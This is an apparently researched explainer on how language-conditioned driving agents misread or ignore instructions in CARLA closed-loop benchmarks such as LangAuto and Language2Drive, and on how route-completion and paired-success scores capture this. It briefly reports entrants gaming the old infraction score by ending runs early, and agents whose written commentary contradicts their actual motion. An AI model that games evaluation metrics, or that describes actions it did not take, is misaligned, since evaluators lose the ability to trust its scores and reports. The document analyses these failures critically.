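# How early misreadings of instructions spread in closed-loop driving and robot control, and why static question-answering tests miss them

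## Driving agents that take instructions in words, and how they are scored

A language-conditioned driving agent is a program that drives a car using sensor readings and instructions in ordinary words, such as "turn left at the next junction". The instructions can come from a passenger or from navigation software. These agents combine end-to-end driving, in which a neural network maps sensor data to motion, with large language models, which can process free-form sentences. Most published tests take place in simulators.

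Suppose a passenger asks for a left turn at the next junction, but the car gives way to traffic and goes straight on. It has hit nothing and broken no traffic law, but it is on the wrong road. This is a misreading, which means an interpretation of an instruction that selects a different manoeuvre, place, order or timing from the one the speaker intended. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same choice as an example, because turning left and going straight can both be safe and feasible at a junction, so only the instruction determines which is correct. *LAD-Drive* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a cruder case from a simulator run, in which an early agent called LMDrive was told to turn left and turned right.

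### The control loop

Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, write an agent of this kind as

a_t = π(o_t, x)

The subscript t counts time steps. The observation o_t is the sensor data at step t, x is the instruction, and a_t is the action, meaning the amount of steering, throttle and brake. The policy, π, is the whole agent treated as a function from inputs to action. The formula doesn't show how each action affects the next observation. Carrying out a_t moves the car slightly, so o_(t+1) depends on a_t as well as on what the other traffic did. The policy then takes o_(t+1) and the same x as its next inputs.

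In the left-turn example, "turn left" and "go straight on" call for much the same action forty metres before the junction, which is to stay in lane and slow down. The actions differ at the mouth of the junction, where an agent that misreads the instruction holds the wheel straight instead of turning it. A second or two later, its cameras show the far exit, and the road the passenger wanted is off to the side. Soon after that, "the next junction" refers to a different junction, so even an agent that now interpreted the instruction perfectly would turn left in the wrong place.

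In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions determine the situations it meets next. A rollout is one complete run, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. In an open-loop test, the agent works on recorded situations, and its output doesn't affect what follows. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common open-loop procedure. The model predicts where the car should be over the next moments, and the examiner measures how far that prediction is from the path the recorded driver took. If the model predicts "straight on" where the driver turned left, the error for that frame goes up, but the next frame still comes from the recording, in which the car is turning left.

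Most current agents of this kind start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces motion. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a VLM condenses images and text into one internal representation and an "action head" converts that representation into something a car can execute. The output is often a list of waypoints, points on the ground that the car should reach at set moments in the near future. It can also be control commands for steering angle, throttle and brake. Some designs instead split the work between a slow VLM that produces guidance and a faster planner that produces the path. When the guidance is text, a researcher can at least read which manoeuvre the VLM chose.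 If a single model goes from pixels and words to waypoints, a misreading may show only in the motion.

### CARLA and LMDrive

Much of the closed-loop evidence comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). It simulates towns, traffic and sensors. Researchers can set the route, weather, time of day, traffic density and random seed, so they can send an agent on the same journey twice and change only the instruction.

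The CARLA team also runs the Leaderboard, a public competition in which agents drive predefined routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* describes a route format that gives each agent a list of positions, each paired with one of six commands, such as LEFT, STRAIGHT or CHANGELANERIGHT. Agents have little to misread, because each command is a symbol from a fixed list, and where "left" could mean two different roads, the organisers suggest that entrants look at the position of the next waypoint.

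LMDrive replaced those symbols with sentences. Shao, Hu and colleagues published it in December 2023, and in *LMDrive* they describe it as the first system to use a large language model for closed-loop, end-to-end driving. By the standards of late 2026 it is a historical starting point, but several later agents build on its design or compare themselves with it. It works in these steps:

1. Four cameras (front, left, right and rear) and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, record the surroundings. A crop from the centre of the front image gives a closer view of distant traffic lights.
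2. A vision encoder converts each frame into 406 tokens, small vectors of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. Of these, 400 describe the surroundings as a map from above, five concern the car's future path and one the traffic light.
3. Carrying out one instruction usually takes hundreds of frames, too many for the language model at 406 tokens each. A component called a Q-Former therefore compresses each frame to four tokens.
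4. A language model with seven billion parameters takes in the instruction together with the tokens of up to forty recent frames. The team left this model frozen, meaning that driving data did not change its weights, and trained the Q-Former and small adapter networks around it.
5. An adapter turns the result into future waypoints and a yes-or-no flag for whether the car has completed the instruction.
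6. Two PID controllers, simple feedback rules that act on the gap between the desired and the actual motion, convert the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake.

In LMDrive, the formula's o_t is a stretch of recent history, so a wrong manoeuvre stays in the model's input for a while after the car makes it.

The training data came from a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal information, which the team ran on 2,500 routes. They cut about three million frames into some 64,000 clips of 2 to 20 seconds and labelled each clip with an instruction to match what the car had done in it. A clip in which the car turned left got a sentence such as "Hang a left at the next crossroads". There are 56 types of instruction, and ChatGPT supplied eight phrasings of each. The model then learned to reproduce the expert's waypoints. Since the labels follow the manoeuvres, ordinary clips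 cannot show a car that has just disobeyed its instruction and has to put that right. (The exceptions to the matching are deliberately misleading instructions, which the team added so that the model would learn to drop them.)

### How LangAuto issues its instructions

Along with the agent, Shao and colleagues released LangAuto, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA that covers eight towns and 16 combinations of weather and daylight. Each route is divided into segments with their own navigation instructions, and the car's position determines when the agent receives a new one. Some instructions give a distance ("After [x] meters, take a left"), others refer to something in view ("Next T-junction, turn left"), and many require no particular maneuver ("Keep going on this road, you're doing great!").

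The main track has routes of three lengths. According to the supplement to *LMDrive*, the long routes average 636 metres and 20.3 navigation instructions, the Short routes 306 metres and 10.8, and the Tiny routes 122 metres and 5.1, or one instruction every 24 to 31 metres. The instruction input x in the control loop is therefore a sequence over the whole route, and each instruction is soon replaced. A misread "keep going" may do no harm before the next instruction arrives, but after a misread turn, the later instructions apply to a road the car is no longer on. An ordinary navigation app would then recalculate the route, whereas LangAuto ends the run once the car has strayed too far.

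One further LangAuto track adds warnings such as "Watch for walkers up front", and another merges some neighbouring instructions into a single long one. The benchmark also includes misleading instructions about 5% of the time, each lasting one or two seconds, such as an order to change lanes on a single-lane road. The agent should refuse these, but the overall score does not separate this ability from the ability to follow valid instructions.

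In March 2026, Schmidt and colleagues still called LangAuto the only closed-loop benchmark in which natural-language directions guide the car. Language2Drive, a benchmark by You and colleagues, has since appeared, and *Expand-and-Prune* (October 2026) still reports LangAuto results.

### Questions with stored answers

Researchers also test driving models on static question-answering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images or clips with questions and reference answers. They score each answer separately. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that DriveLM, a large benchmark of this kind, has about 440,000 question-answer pairs covering perception (what is there?), prediction (what will it do?), and planning (what should the car do?).

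For example, a test item might show a picture of a junction with a green light and an oncoming cyclist, and ask, "The passenger wants to turn left here. What should the car do?" The reference answer is "Wait for the cyclist, then turn left." In a multiple-choice version, the model earns the point if it picks the right letter. A free-text version needs a measure of how close the model's answer is to the reference. BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr measure how much the wording overlaps, or a language model such as GPT can grade the answer. DriveLM's final score combines multiple-choice accuracy, GPT grades for planning answers, word overlap for perception answers and a check on whether the model named the right objects.

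The answer "Wait for the cyclist, then turn right" shares six of its seven words with the reference, which is one reason to be cautious about word-overlap scores. A larger difference from driving is that the model's answer doesn't move a car or affect the next picture, which comes from the same fixed set. *Rethinking Language's Role* lists DriveLM as a closed-loop benchmark, but DriveLM's question-answering score is open loop in the sense used here. *DRIFT* (2026) reports overlap scores for language quality and separately evaluates driving in closed loop, because a planner's actions affect the states that follow.

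### Route completion, infractions and the driving score

LangAuto takes its three scores from the CARLA Leaderboard. Route completion (RC) is the share of the planned route that the agent drives before the run ends:

RC = 100 × (distance driven along the route) / (length of the route)

The infraction score (IS) is a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation, so higher is better. CARLA's own pages call it the infraction penalty. Under Leaderboard 1.0 it is

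IS = 0.50^a × 0.60^b × 0.65^c × 0.70^d × 0.80^e

where a counts collisions with pedestrians, b collisions with other vehicles, c collisions with static objects, d red lights run and e stop signs run. Driving off the road has no fixed factor. The distance that the car covers off-road simply earns no credit. The driving score (DS) multiplies the two for each route and then averages over all N routes:

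DS = (RC_1 × IS_1 + RC_2 × IS_2 + … + RC_N × IS_N) / N

Averaging the driving scores of individual routes gives a slightly different result from multiplying average route completion by the average infraction score. On the long LangAuto routes, LMDrive's published averages are 46.5 for route completion and 0.81 for infraction score. Their product is 37.7, but the published driving score is 36.2.

The factors depend on the version of the Leaderboard. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keep the five factors above. They add a factor of 0.70 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, another 0.70 for taking more than four minutes over a scenario that can block the car, and a variable penalty for driving too slowly. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, use a different formula:

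IS = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | IS after one such infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

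A single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount under both formulas, but the difference grows as infractions accumulate. CARLA changed the rule in March 2025 because entrants had learned to exploit the old one by deliberately ending runs early. Under the old rule, a car that runs one red light in every tenth of a route scores 30 × 0.70³ = 10.3 if it stops after 30% of the route, and 100 × 0.70¹⁰ = 2.8 if it drives to the end. Under the new rule, it scores 13.6 if it stops early and 20 if it finishes.

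CARLA's sample results file does not match the documented scoring rules. All three versions of the documentation page print the same file, for a car that ran a red light and then left its route after completing 25.4% of it. The file gives an infraction score of 0.8 and a driving score of 20.32. The driving score would be 17.78 with the listed factor of 0.70 and 18.1 with the 2.1 formula. The sample is probably left over from an earlier set of values, and the listed factors are the ones to use.

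Some events end a run outright, and these rules are the same in all three versions:

- The car deviates more than 30 metres from the assigned route.
- The agent takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time, which CARLA records as "agent blocked".
- The route takes too long to finish.
- The simulator and the agent's program fail to communicate for 60 seconds.
- The agent's code produces an error.

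A misread turn usually triggers the first of these rules. Shao and colleagues treat a large deviation as a violation of the instruction, mark the run as a failure and stop it. At 30 km/h a car covers 30 metres in under four seconds, so a run can end very soon after the wrong turn. Deviation has no penalty factor of its own and lowers the driving score only through route completion. If a car on a 400-metre route drives cleanly but goes straight on at 160 metres, where it should have turned left, it gets an RC of 40, an IS of 1 and a DS of 40. The same mistake at 40 metres gives a DS of 10, and at 380 metres a DS of 95. A car that obeys every instruction but runs one red light gets 70. The driving score therefore depends heavily on where along the route a misreading happens. A short run also gives the car less chance to hit anything, so an agent that follows instructions badly can still get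 a good infraction score. A misreading that keeps the car within 30 metres of its route, such as a change into the wrong lane, may go unrecorded.

LMDrive's code runs on CARLA 0.9.10.1, the simulator release for Leaderboard 1.0, so LangAuto scores should follow the multiplicative rule. Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes without spoken-style instructions, also multiplies penalties. Jia and colleagues give the example of three runs that each complete 90% of a route. The car runs zero, one and two red lights, and the scores are 90, 63 and 44.1. They also report a success rate, which is the share of routes the car finishes in time with no infractions. *BLUE* (June 2026) still describes multiplicative penalties. CARLA advises against comparing results between Leaderboard versions 2.0 and 2.1 because infraction scores are generally higher under 2.1's new formula.

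LMDrive's driving score varies by about ten points between groups, even with the same scoring rule and unchanged instructions. On the Tiny routes, Shao and colleagues reported 66.5, Schmidt and colleagues got 60.7 when they ran the released model, and Hamid and colleagues got 70.4 in the unaltered baseline of their rewording experiment. On the long routes, the three scores were 36.2, 26.8 and 35.6, respectively. The groups may have used different language models inside LMDrive, and their set-ups surely differed in other ways.

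## How an instruction is misread or ignored

When a passenger says "turn left" and the car goes straight on, the agent may have misunderstood the words, or it may have been going straight on whatever the passenger said. The passenger can't tell which happened, but the two failures need different repairs. An agent that misunderstands has to get better at language, while one that ignores the instruction may already process language well and needs training in which the correct action depends on the instruction.

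### Six kinds of failure

In the table below, the sentences about the intersection and the parking bays come from Language2Drive, the benchmark by You and colleagues. The sentence about the van comes from *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026), which tests passenger-style instructions on recorded drives.

| What goes wrong | Instruction | What the car does |
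|---|---|---|
| Direction | "Turn left at this intersection." | Goes straight on |
| Referent | "Take the second exit." | Turns too early, because the agent counted a petrol-station entrance as the first exit |
| Order | "First visit B208, then go to F206." | Drives to F206 first |
| Timing | "Merge right after the silver van passes." | Merges in front of the van |
| Missing detail, filled by a guess | "Turn right here." | Takes the wrong one of two openings |
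| No effect | "Turn left at this intersection." | Goes straight on, as it would have done without the instruction |

In the first five rows, the agent misinterprets the instruction. In the last row, it may not interpret the instruction at all, although the wording and the result are the same as in the first row.

Spoken instructions often leave out detail. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) recorded a single passenger directing a driver in one city while Google Maps ran silently, and compared the 87 manoeuvres that both announced. The app named the road 93% of the time and gave a distance 34% of the time. The passenger almost never named a road, never gave a distance, and used words like "here" or "now" for 44% of the manoeuvres. An agent has to infer the missing detail from the camera image, which sometimes allows more than one interpretation. In a street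 scene shown by Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, "keep left here" could reasonably mean either entering a car park on the left or carrying on ahead to the left of some traffic cones.

Timing is hard for a different reason. The passenger's first instruction came a median of 22.8 seconds before the manoeuvre was complete, but the models that Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested plan only 3 to 6.4 seconds ahead. For most of the approach, a model that has ignored the instruction therefore produces the same plan as one that is waiting for the right moment to follow it.

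Some agents also write a sentence about what they are doing, but it is an unreliable guide to how they interpreted the instruction. In one Language2Drive test, the instruction was "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck." The agent overtook the truck, and its text described the overtaking. In another test, the same agent was told to keep its lane and did so, but its text described a lane change. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model whose text describes a change to the left lane while its planned path stays in the current lane.

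*Commit2Drive* (2026) measured how loosely a driving model's plan can follow its own commentary. It tested SimLingo, a VLA from 2025 that writes a short commentary on what the car should do and then plans a path. Researchers replaced the commentary with a decision of their own and had the model plan again. The new plan matched "accelerate" in 67% of cases, "stop" in 29%, "keep speed" in 20% and "slow down" in 13%. An agent's motion, preferably under more than one instruction, is therefore the safest evidence of how it interpreted an instruction.

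### One scene, two instructions

Language2Drive (You et al., released in October 2026) has an agent drive each scene twice, under two different instructions. Both instructions are safe and feasible, but carrying out one rules out the other. For example, the agent may be told to turn left or go straight on, to pass the slow truck or stay behind it, or to park in bay B204 or bay B205. Both runs start with the same map, traffic, recent history and random seed, so only the instruction differs. Only the scoring program receives the destination and the turn command, because an agent given a target point on the left-hand road could turn left without using the instruction.

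The main test has 64 pairs in CARLA, sixteen in each of four groups:

- single manoeuvres, such as a turn at a junction or a change of lane;
- behaviour that has to last for a stretch of road, such as holding a speed or staying behind another vehicle;
- named places, including streets, areas of a port and individual parking bays;
- small programs, which involve an order of visits, a condition ("If E101 is occupied, park in E102") or a place to remember and return to.

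Every instruction comes in three wordings. That makes 64 × 2 × 3 = 384 rollouts for each agent, or 192 pairs of runs.

A program judges each run from the car's movements. For a left turn, the car must enter the left exit and must not meet the criterion for going straight on. The usual parking check requires the car to be inside the correct bay to within 20 centimetres, no more than 15 degrees off the correct heading, and practically stationary for three seconds. A run also fails if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or misses the deadline. To check that the tasks are possible, You and colleagues used a driver with access to the simulator's internal data. They state that this driver completed both halves of every pair, but the appendix documents this fully only for a second set of scenes. For CARLA, it lists 47 targeted checks.

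### Individual and paired success

Let s_0 be 1 if the agent carries out the first instruction of a pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let s_1 be the same for the second. The two main scores are

individual success = 100 × average of (s_0 + s_1) / 2

paired success = 100 × average of (s_0 × s_1)

You et al. call these the strict instruction success rate (SISR) and counterfactual paired success (CFPS). The average is taken over the wordings of each pair, then over the pairs.

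In a test that pairs "turn left" with "go straight" at each junction, an agent that always turns left succeeds on every "turn left" and fails on every "go straight", so s_0 = 1 and s_1 = 0. Its individual success is 100 × (1 + 0)/2 = 50, and its paired success is 100 × (1 × 0) = 0. An agent that carries out both instructions at half of the junctions and neither at the others scores 50 on both measures. Paired success therefore distinguishes an agent that ignores instructions from one that follows them half the time, while individual success does not.

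In general, the gap between the scores is half the percentage of pairs in which exactly one run succeeds.

An agent that ignores the instruction and chooses at random at each junction goes the right way in both runs a quarter of the time, so it scores 25 on paired success. Giving both runs the same random seed is supposed to make the agent choose the same way each time, but You and colleagues point out that this may fail when parts of the software run asynchronously. A few successful pairs are therefore weak evidence that an agent used the instruction, while a paired success score well above 25 would be strong evidence.

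### What the agents did in CARLA

No agent came anywhere near 25.

| Agent | Successful runs out of 384 | Individual success | Successful pairs out of 192 | Paired success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 12.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 8.07 | 2 | 1.04 |
| SimLingo | 30 | 7.81 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| OneVL | 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

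The six agents had 118 successful runs between them. For 110 of these (93.2%), the agent failed when given the opposite instruction. LMDrive had the most successes but never followed both instructions in a pair. SimLingo took the requested exit under both instructions at two junctions. Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, followed both instructions in one pair about lanes and one about passing or following a slow vehicle.

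None of these pairs passed with all three wordings. SimLingo passed the test with "Turn left at this intersection." With "Take the left turn at the junction" and "At this intersection, go left", it met a looser criterion for turning left but failed the safety check. That is a driving error and hardly a misreading. Each wording had only one run, so some of the variation may be unrelated to the wording.

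The 93.2% figure, which is central to the case made by You et al., is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is roughly what one would expect from agents that are simply bad at the tasks. When success is this rare, an agent that succeeds on one instruction of a pair will usually fail the other by chance. If success on one instruction had no bearing on success on the other, the individual rates in the table would produce about five successful pairs, compared with the four observed, and would leave about 91% of successes unpaired.

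In 1,038 of the 1,152 pairs of runs (90%), the agent carried out neither instruction, but many of these failures say little about how well the agents understand language. Tasks with an order of visits, a condition or a remembered place produced no successes in 504 runs, though the agents may have failed for reasons other than getting the sequence wrong. In the one remembered-place task that You and colleagues describe in detail, Alpamayo 1.5 drove less than 14 metres in each run and stood still for about 95% of the time. In the run they inspected, it had hit a static object. When an agent gets stuck before reaching the first place, we can't tell whether it would have visited the places in the right order.

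### Two requests, almost the same path

The better evidence that agents ignore instructions comes from how little their driving changes when the instruction does.

You et al. ran a second closed-loop test with eight agents and 30 pairs of instructions, in simulated scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. Alpamayo 1.5 drove every run without colliding or leaving the road, for a safety score of 100%. It also scored 97.17 for progress along the reference path, which the paper calls a driving score, though it isn't the same as CARLA's. But it carried out only 7 of the 60 instructions and completed no pair. The eight agents together completed one pair out of 240, in which SimLingo held 3–7 km/h for one instruction and 8–12 km/h for the other.

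A model can score well for progress without following its instruction. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was told to keep its lane in one run and to move one lane to the left in another. It carried out only the first instruction but scored 100 for progress both times, because the progress score accepts a car up to five metres from the reference path, which is more than the width of a lane.

Some of these tasks are hard even for an agent that understands the instruction. One pair, for example, requires 19.25–20.75 km/h in one run and 21.25–22.75 km/h in the other. But an agent that was trying to follow both instructions should at least drive differently in the two runs. Alpamayo 1.5's positions in the two runs of a pair differed by a median of only 15 centimetres, and its speeds in the speed tasks differed by a median of only 0.21 km/h.

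The same thing happens in open-loop tests, where no controller or vehicle physics can interfere. Using recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, You and colleagues collected 441 pairs of instructions, each pair with two five-second reference paths that were 3.962 metres apart on average. Switching from one instruction to the other moved the paths predicted by four models by only 0.178 to 0.355 metres, less than a tenth of the distance between the reference paths.

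They also scored 241 pairs from these recordings for whether the predicted path met the request, such as stopping or driving on. Success was common enough here to make the comparison with chance meaningful. The four models met between 34% and 38% of individual requests. If the two outcomes in a pair were unrelated, and each request equally easy, they should have met both requests in about 12% to 15% of pairs. Three of the models never did, and the fourth did in 1.24%. Like the always-left agent, each model had a plan for the scene, which in many cases happened to suit one of the two requests.

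You et al. suggest that the training data is the cause. If every training scene comes with a single expert path and a sentence that describes it, a model can learn to reproduce the path from the picture alone. LMDrive was trained on clips of this type.

### Why Action Dreaming gives better marks

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had made the same diagnosis a year earlier in *SimLingo* and tried to remove the cause. They computed several possible futures for the car from a single moment in CARLA, such as a lane change, a sharp slowdown or a path towards a traffic cone. To do this, they used a simple model of the car's motion and replayed the other traffic as recorded. They then paired each future with a matching instruction. Because the same picture now has several correct answers, a model can't get them all right without using the instruction. They called the method Action Dreaming because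 some of the instructions are dangerous and the car never carries them out.

Action Dreaming is also a test, in which the model receives a frame from a town it did not train on and an instruction to speed up, slow down, reach a given speed, change lane or drive towards an object. Each type of instruction has its own rule for whether the predicted path counts as a success. SimLingo succeeded 72.96% of the time, compared with 28.22% for a version trained only on CARLA's standard commands. In March 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that their model, LinkVLA, succeeded 87.16% of the time overall and 97.42% on lane changes.

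These results can't come from default behaviour. LinkVLA succeeded on 96.48% of the instructions to go faster and 65.57% of those to go slower, which add up to 162%. A model that ignored the words would make the same plan for either instruction, and no plan can satisfy both, so its total could not exceed 100%, provided that both instructions apply to the same frames.

SimLingo scored about 73% on Action Dreaming and had a paired success of 1.04 in Language2Drive's CARLA runs. Action Dreaming uses instructions for simple, immediate changes of the kind SimLingo was trained on, and its prompt contains a flag that switches the model into following instructions. Language2Drive's instructions involve named streets and particular parking bays, on maps that are partly new. The car must also complete the task safely, then do the same for the opposite instruction. The main difference is that Action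 Dreaming scores a single plan, which no car has to drive. A plan covers 20 metres of path in LinkVLA, which copies SimLingo's output format.

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction following alone, using 210 closed-loop routes in CARLA with no other traffic and every light green, so that there is no reason in the scene to depart from an instruction. SimLingo completed none of the lane changes requested in words, although its open-loop success rate on lane changes was 83%.

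Despite this striking drop, SimLingo still responds to instructions in closed loop. Across all types of manoeuvre, the best SimLingo variant followed 55.6% of the instructions on these routes, compared with 83.0% for Xie and colleagues' own model. *Commit2Drive* inserted speed instructions into thousands of frames from SimLingo's own closed-loop driving. The resulting plans followed "stop" in 99.6% of cases, "slower" in 94.1% and "faster" in 99.9%. Speed instructions evidently still work in situations created by the agent's own driving, at least for one plan at a time.

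It is less clear why lane changes fail. One possibility is that a lane change takes many successive plans, most of which start with the car partly across the line. The Action Dreaming examples branch off from an expert's driving, so they may contain few starts like that. A model that tends to steer back to the middle of its lane would also undo the manoeuvre.

### Comparing with no instruction at all

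When a run with an instruction fails, the failures in the first and last rows of the table are equally likely. A second run without the instruction can often distinguish them. If the car behaves the same way in both runs, the instruction had no effect. If the instruction changed what the car did but the behavior was still wrong, the agent misread it.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer made this comparison with recordings of 321 approaches to real intersections. They froze each recording 15 metres and 5 metres before the stop line and asked each model for a legal manoeuvre other than the one the driver made. They then ran each model on the same frames without an instruction. The gain from the instruction is the rate at which the model's plans matched the requested manoeuvre with the instruction, minus the rate without it.

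| Model and input | Matches the request at 15 m / 5 m | Gain over no instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA, sentence | 29% / 27% | 0 / 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, sentence | 31% / 27% | 2 / 2 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence | 43% / 34% | 19 / 21 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command | 78% / 89% | 54 / 77 |

Impromptu-VLA serves as a control because its developers did not train it to take instructions, yet it still matched the request more than a quarter of the time. Alpamayo 1.5 matched nearly one request in three, but it would have matched almost all of those without the instruction. In most of its failures here, the instruction had no effect. It may do better with its full set of cameras, since Martinez-Sanchez and Greer adapted every model to a single front view.

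Qwen-Drive differs from the other cases and is the strongest candidate for misreading in these results. The command in the last row is a symbol from a fixed list, like the ones on the CARLA Leaderboard. With this command, the model planned the requested manoeuvre most of the time, so it was capable of doing so. With the sentence alone, it mostly didn't. The sentence did change its plans, but not enough, or not in the right direction.

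A driving model can predict turns accurately while making little use of the instruction. On a separate set of passenger-directed drives, Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model in the same family, correctly predicted 90% of the left turns and 88% of the right turns. Removing the passenger's instruction changed its average error by one centimetre, presumably because the approach already indicated where the driver was going. When Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested it with instructions for manoeuvres the driver hadn't made, the instruction improved its results by 8 points at 15 metres and 2 points at 5 metres.

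Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer ran a similar check on OpenEMMA, an open-source planner built on a general-purpose VLM. After they excluded about twenty scenes with absurd predictions, the planner's average error was 2.88 metres without an instruction and 2.93 metres with one. Using whichever wording gave the lowest error in each scene reduced the average to 2.73 metres, which they take as a sign that phrasing matters. It may matter, but the lowest of several slightly random errors will usually be lower than a single one even if phrasing has no effect.

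Many apparent misreadings are probably failures to use the instruction at all. The case is strongest for Alpamayo 1.5 and the models that You and colleagues tested on recorded drives. It is weak for SimLingo, which clearly responds to some instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports robot arms that also follow the image rather than the words. A single success doesn't show that any of these agents used the instruction, because an agent whose default behavior happens to match the request scores the same as one that follows it.

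The two faults also cause errors at different points in a journey. An agent that misreads sentences will go wrong where the wording is awkward, and a clearer sentence may prevent the error. If the agent follows its default instead, it will go wrong wherever the route departs from what it would have done anyway, however the passenger words the instruction. Such an agent would look steady in an experiment like the one by Hamid and colleagues, which repeats a route with reworded instructions, because it isn't using the words.

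## How one wrong manoeuvre spreads, and when the agent recovers

Within a few seconds of missing a turn, the car is on a road that its remaining instructions don't describe. The table shows an invented example of a car moving at a steady 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. Its route turns left at a junction and then right at a T-junction. The 30-metre limit is the one LangAuto uses.

| Time and position | What the car does | What the instruction refers to |
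|---|---|---|
| 4 s before the turning point, 33 m away | Keeps its speed when it should be slowing down | "Turn left at the next junction" means the correct junction |
| At the turning point | Holds the wheel straight | Still the correct junction |
| 2 s later, 17 m past | Enters a road that isn't on the route | "The next junction" now means one further on |
| 3.6 s later, 30 m past | Reaches the deviation limit, so LangAuto ends the run | |
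| 10 s later, if the run continued | Turns left at the second junction | The instruction fits the scene but not the route |
| 20 s later | Reaches a crossroads | "Next T-junction, turn right" matches nothing in view |

The left turn at ten seconds is the second wrong choice, and the agent makes it by following its instruction correctly. After that, the car may drive further from its destination, stop because nothing fits the instruction, or swerve late towards an exit and hit something.

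The agent's first error can be turning at the wrong time. In *BEVDriver*, Winter, Azer and Flohr (2025) describe an agent built on LMDrive's design that may respond to "In [x] meters, turn left" by turning at the next opportunity. Hamid and colleagues observed that vague instructions delayed the start of a turn or made it unsteady. But not every timing error grows. In one of their examples, a paraphrase changed when the car began its turn and how sharply it steered, but the car still took the correct exit.

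One wrong choice could plausibly lead to a second, but researchers have mostly measured the start and end of this chain, not the middle. Hamid and colleagues sorted failed runs into those that left the route and those that stalled or ran out of time. Vague instructions such as "Make a turn up ahead" mostly led to route deviations, while misspelt ones led to more stalls. They write that misinterpretations "can compound over time", but their data cover only route totals and endings, and they leave the question of which words or scenes trigger a failure to future work.

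LangAuto could hardly measure the infractions caused by a misread turn, because the run ends 30 metres after the missed turn. On the long routes, Shao and colleagues recorded 1.78 collisions and red-light violations per kilometre for LMDrive, or about 0.05 per 30 metres. The true rate is probably higher for a car in the wrong lane, but these infractions will still usually happen after the run has ended.

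### The same mistake at 150 and 850 metres

The driving score also depends on where the run ends. On a 1,000 m route, a car that commits no infractions but takes a wrong turn at 150 m gets a route completion of 15%, an infraction score of 1 and a driving score of 15. If the same misreading causes the wrong turn at 850 m instead, again with no infractions, the driving score is 85.

The late wrong turn scores higher than a completed route on which the car ran one red light (70), while the early one scores lower than a completed route on which the car hit a pedestrian (50). Later misreadings don't count, so an agent that would have misread one instruction on the route can get the same 15 as one that would have misread five.

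An agent's infraction score can improve when it gets lost. When Hamid and colleagues gave BEVDriver vague instructions on the long routes, its average route completion fell from 59.7 to 32.0, while its infraction score rose from 0.820 to 0.949. If infractions had kept occurring at the same rate per metre, the shorter distance alone would have raised the score to roughly 0.90. When Winter and colleagues trained BEVDriver for longer, its completion on the Short routes rose from 68.0 to 77.8 and its infraction score fell from 0.94 to 0.87, which they attribute partly to the car staying on its route more often.

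### Unfamiliar views and target points

Several things can keep a car off its route after the first error, and they need different fixes. One is an unfamiliar view. An agent that learns by copying an expert mostly sees the road from the middle of the correct lane during training. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the expert never was, where the agent's next output is less reliable, so the error can grow. Theory gives bounds on this growth, and training on the agent's own driving can reduce it.

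Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, investigated why several CARLA agents completed most of their routes although they were trained only on an expert's recordings. These agents received their route as target points, map positions in the centre of the lane that were about 30 metres apart on average. The researchers trained versions of TransFuser, a widely used driving network, with and without target points.

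| Route information | Extra training on displaced views | Route completion | Deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from a fixed list | No | 56 | 0.86 |
| Commands from a fixed list | Yes | 54 | 0.99 |
| Target points | No | 84 | 0.00 |

Each row averages nine evaluations (three training runs, each tested three times) on 16 routes in towns that were not in the training data. The cars that used the commands had no free-form sentence to misread, yet they left the route almost once per kilometre.

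To see how target points helped, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then bent towards the nearest target point. The network had learned to steer towards these points because the expert had always driven through them. Steering towards them brought the car back to the lane centre and to familiar views, so each point in effect reset the steering error.

Steering toward the next point fails when that point is far away. The network may aim straight at a point beyond a bend and cut across the opposing lane. Jaeger and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how the network summarises the scene. The original method averaged image features over the whole area, which discarded their positions. A replacement that kept the positions raised route completion from 84 to 93.

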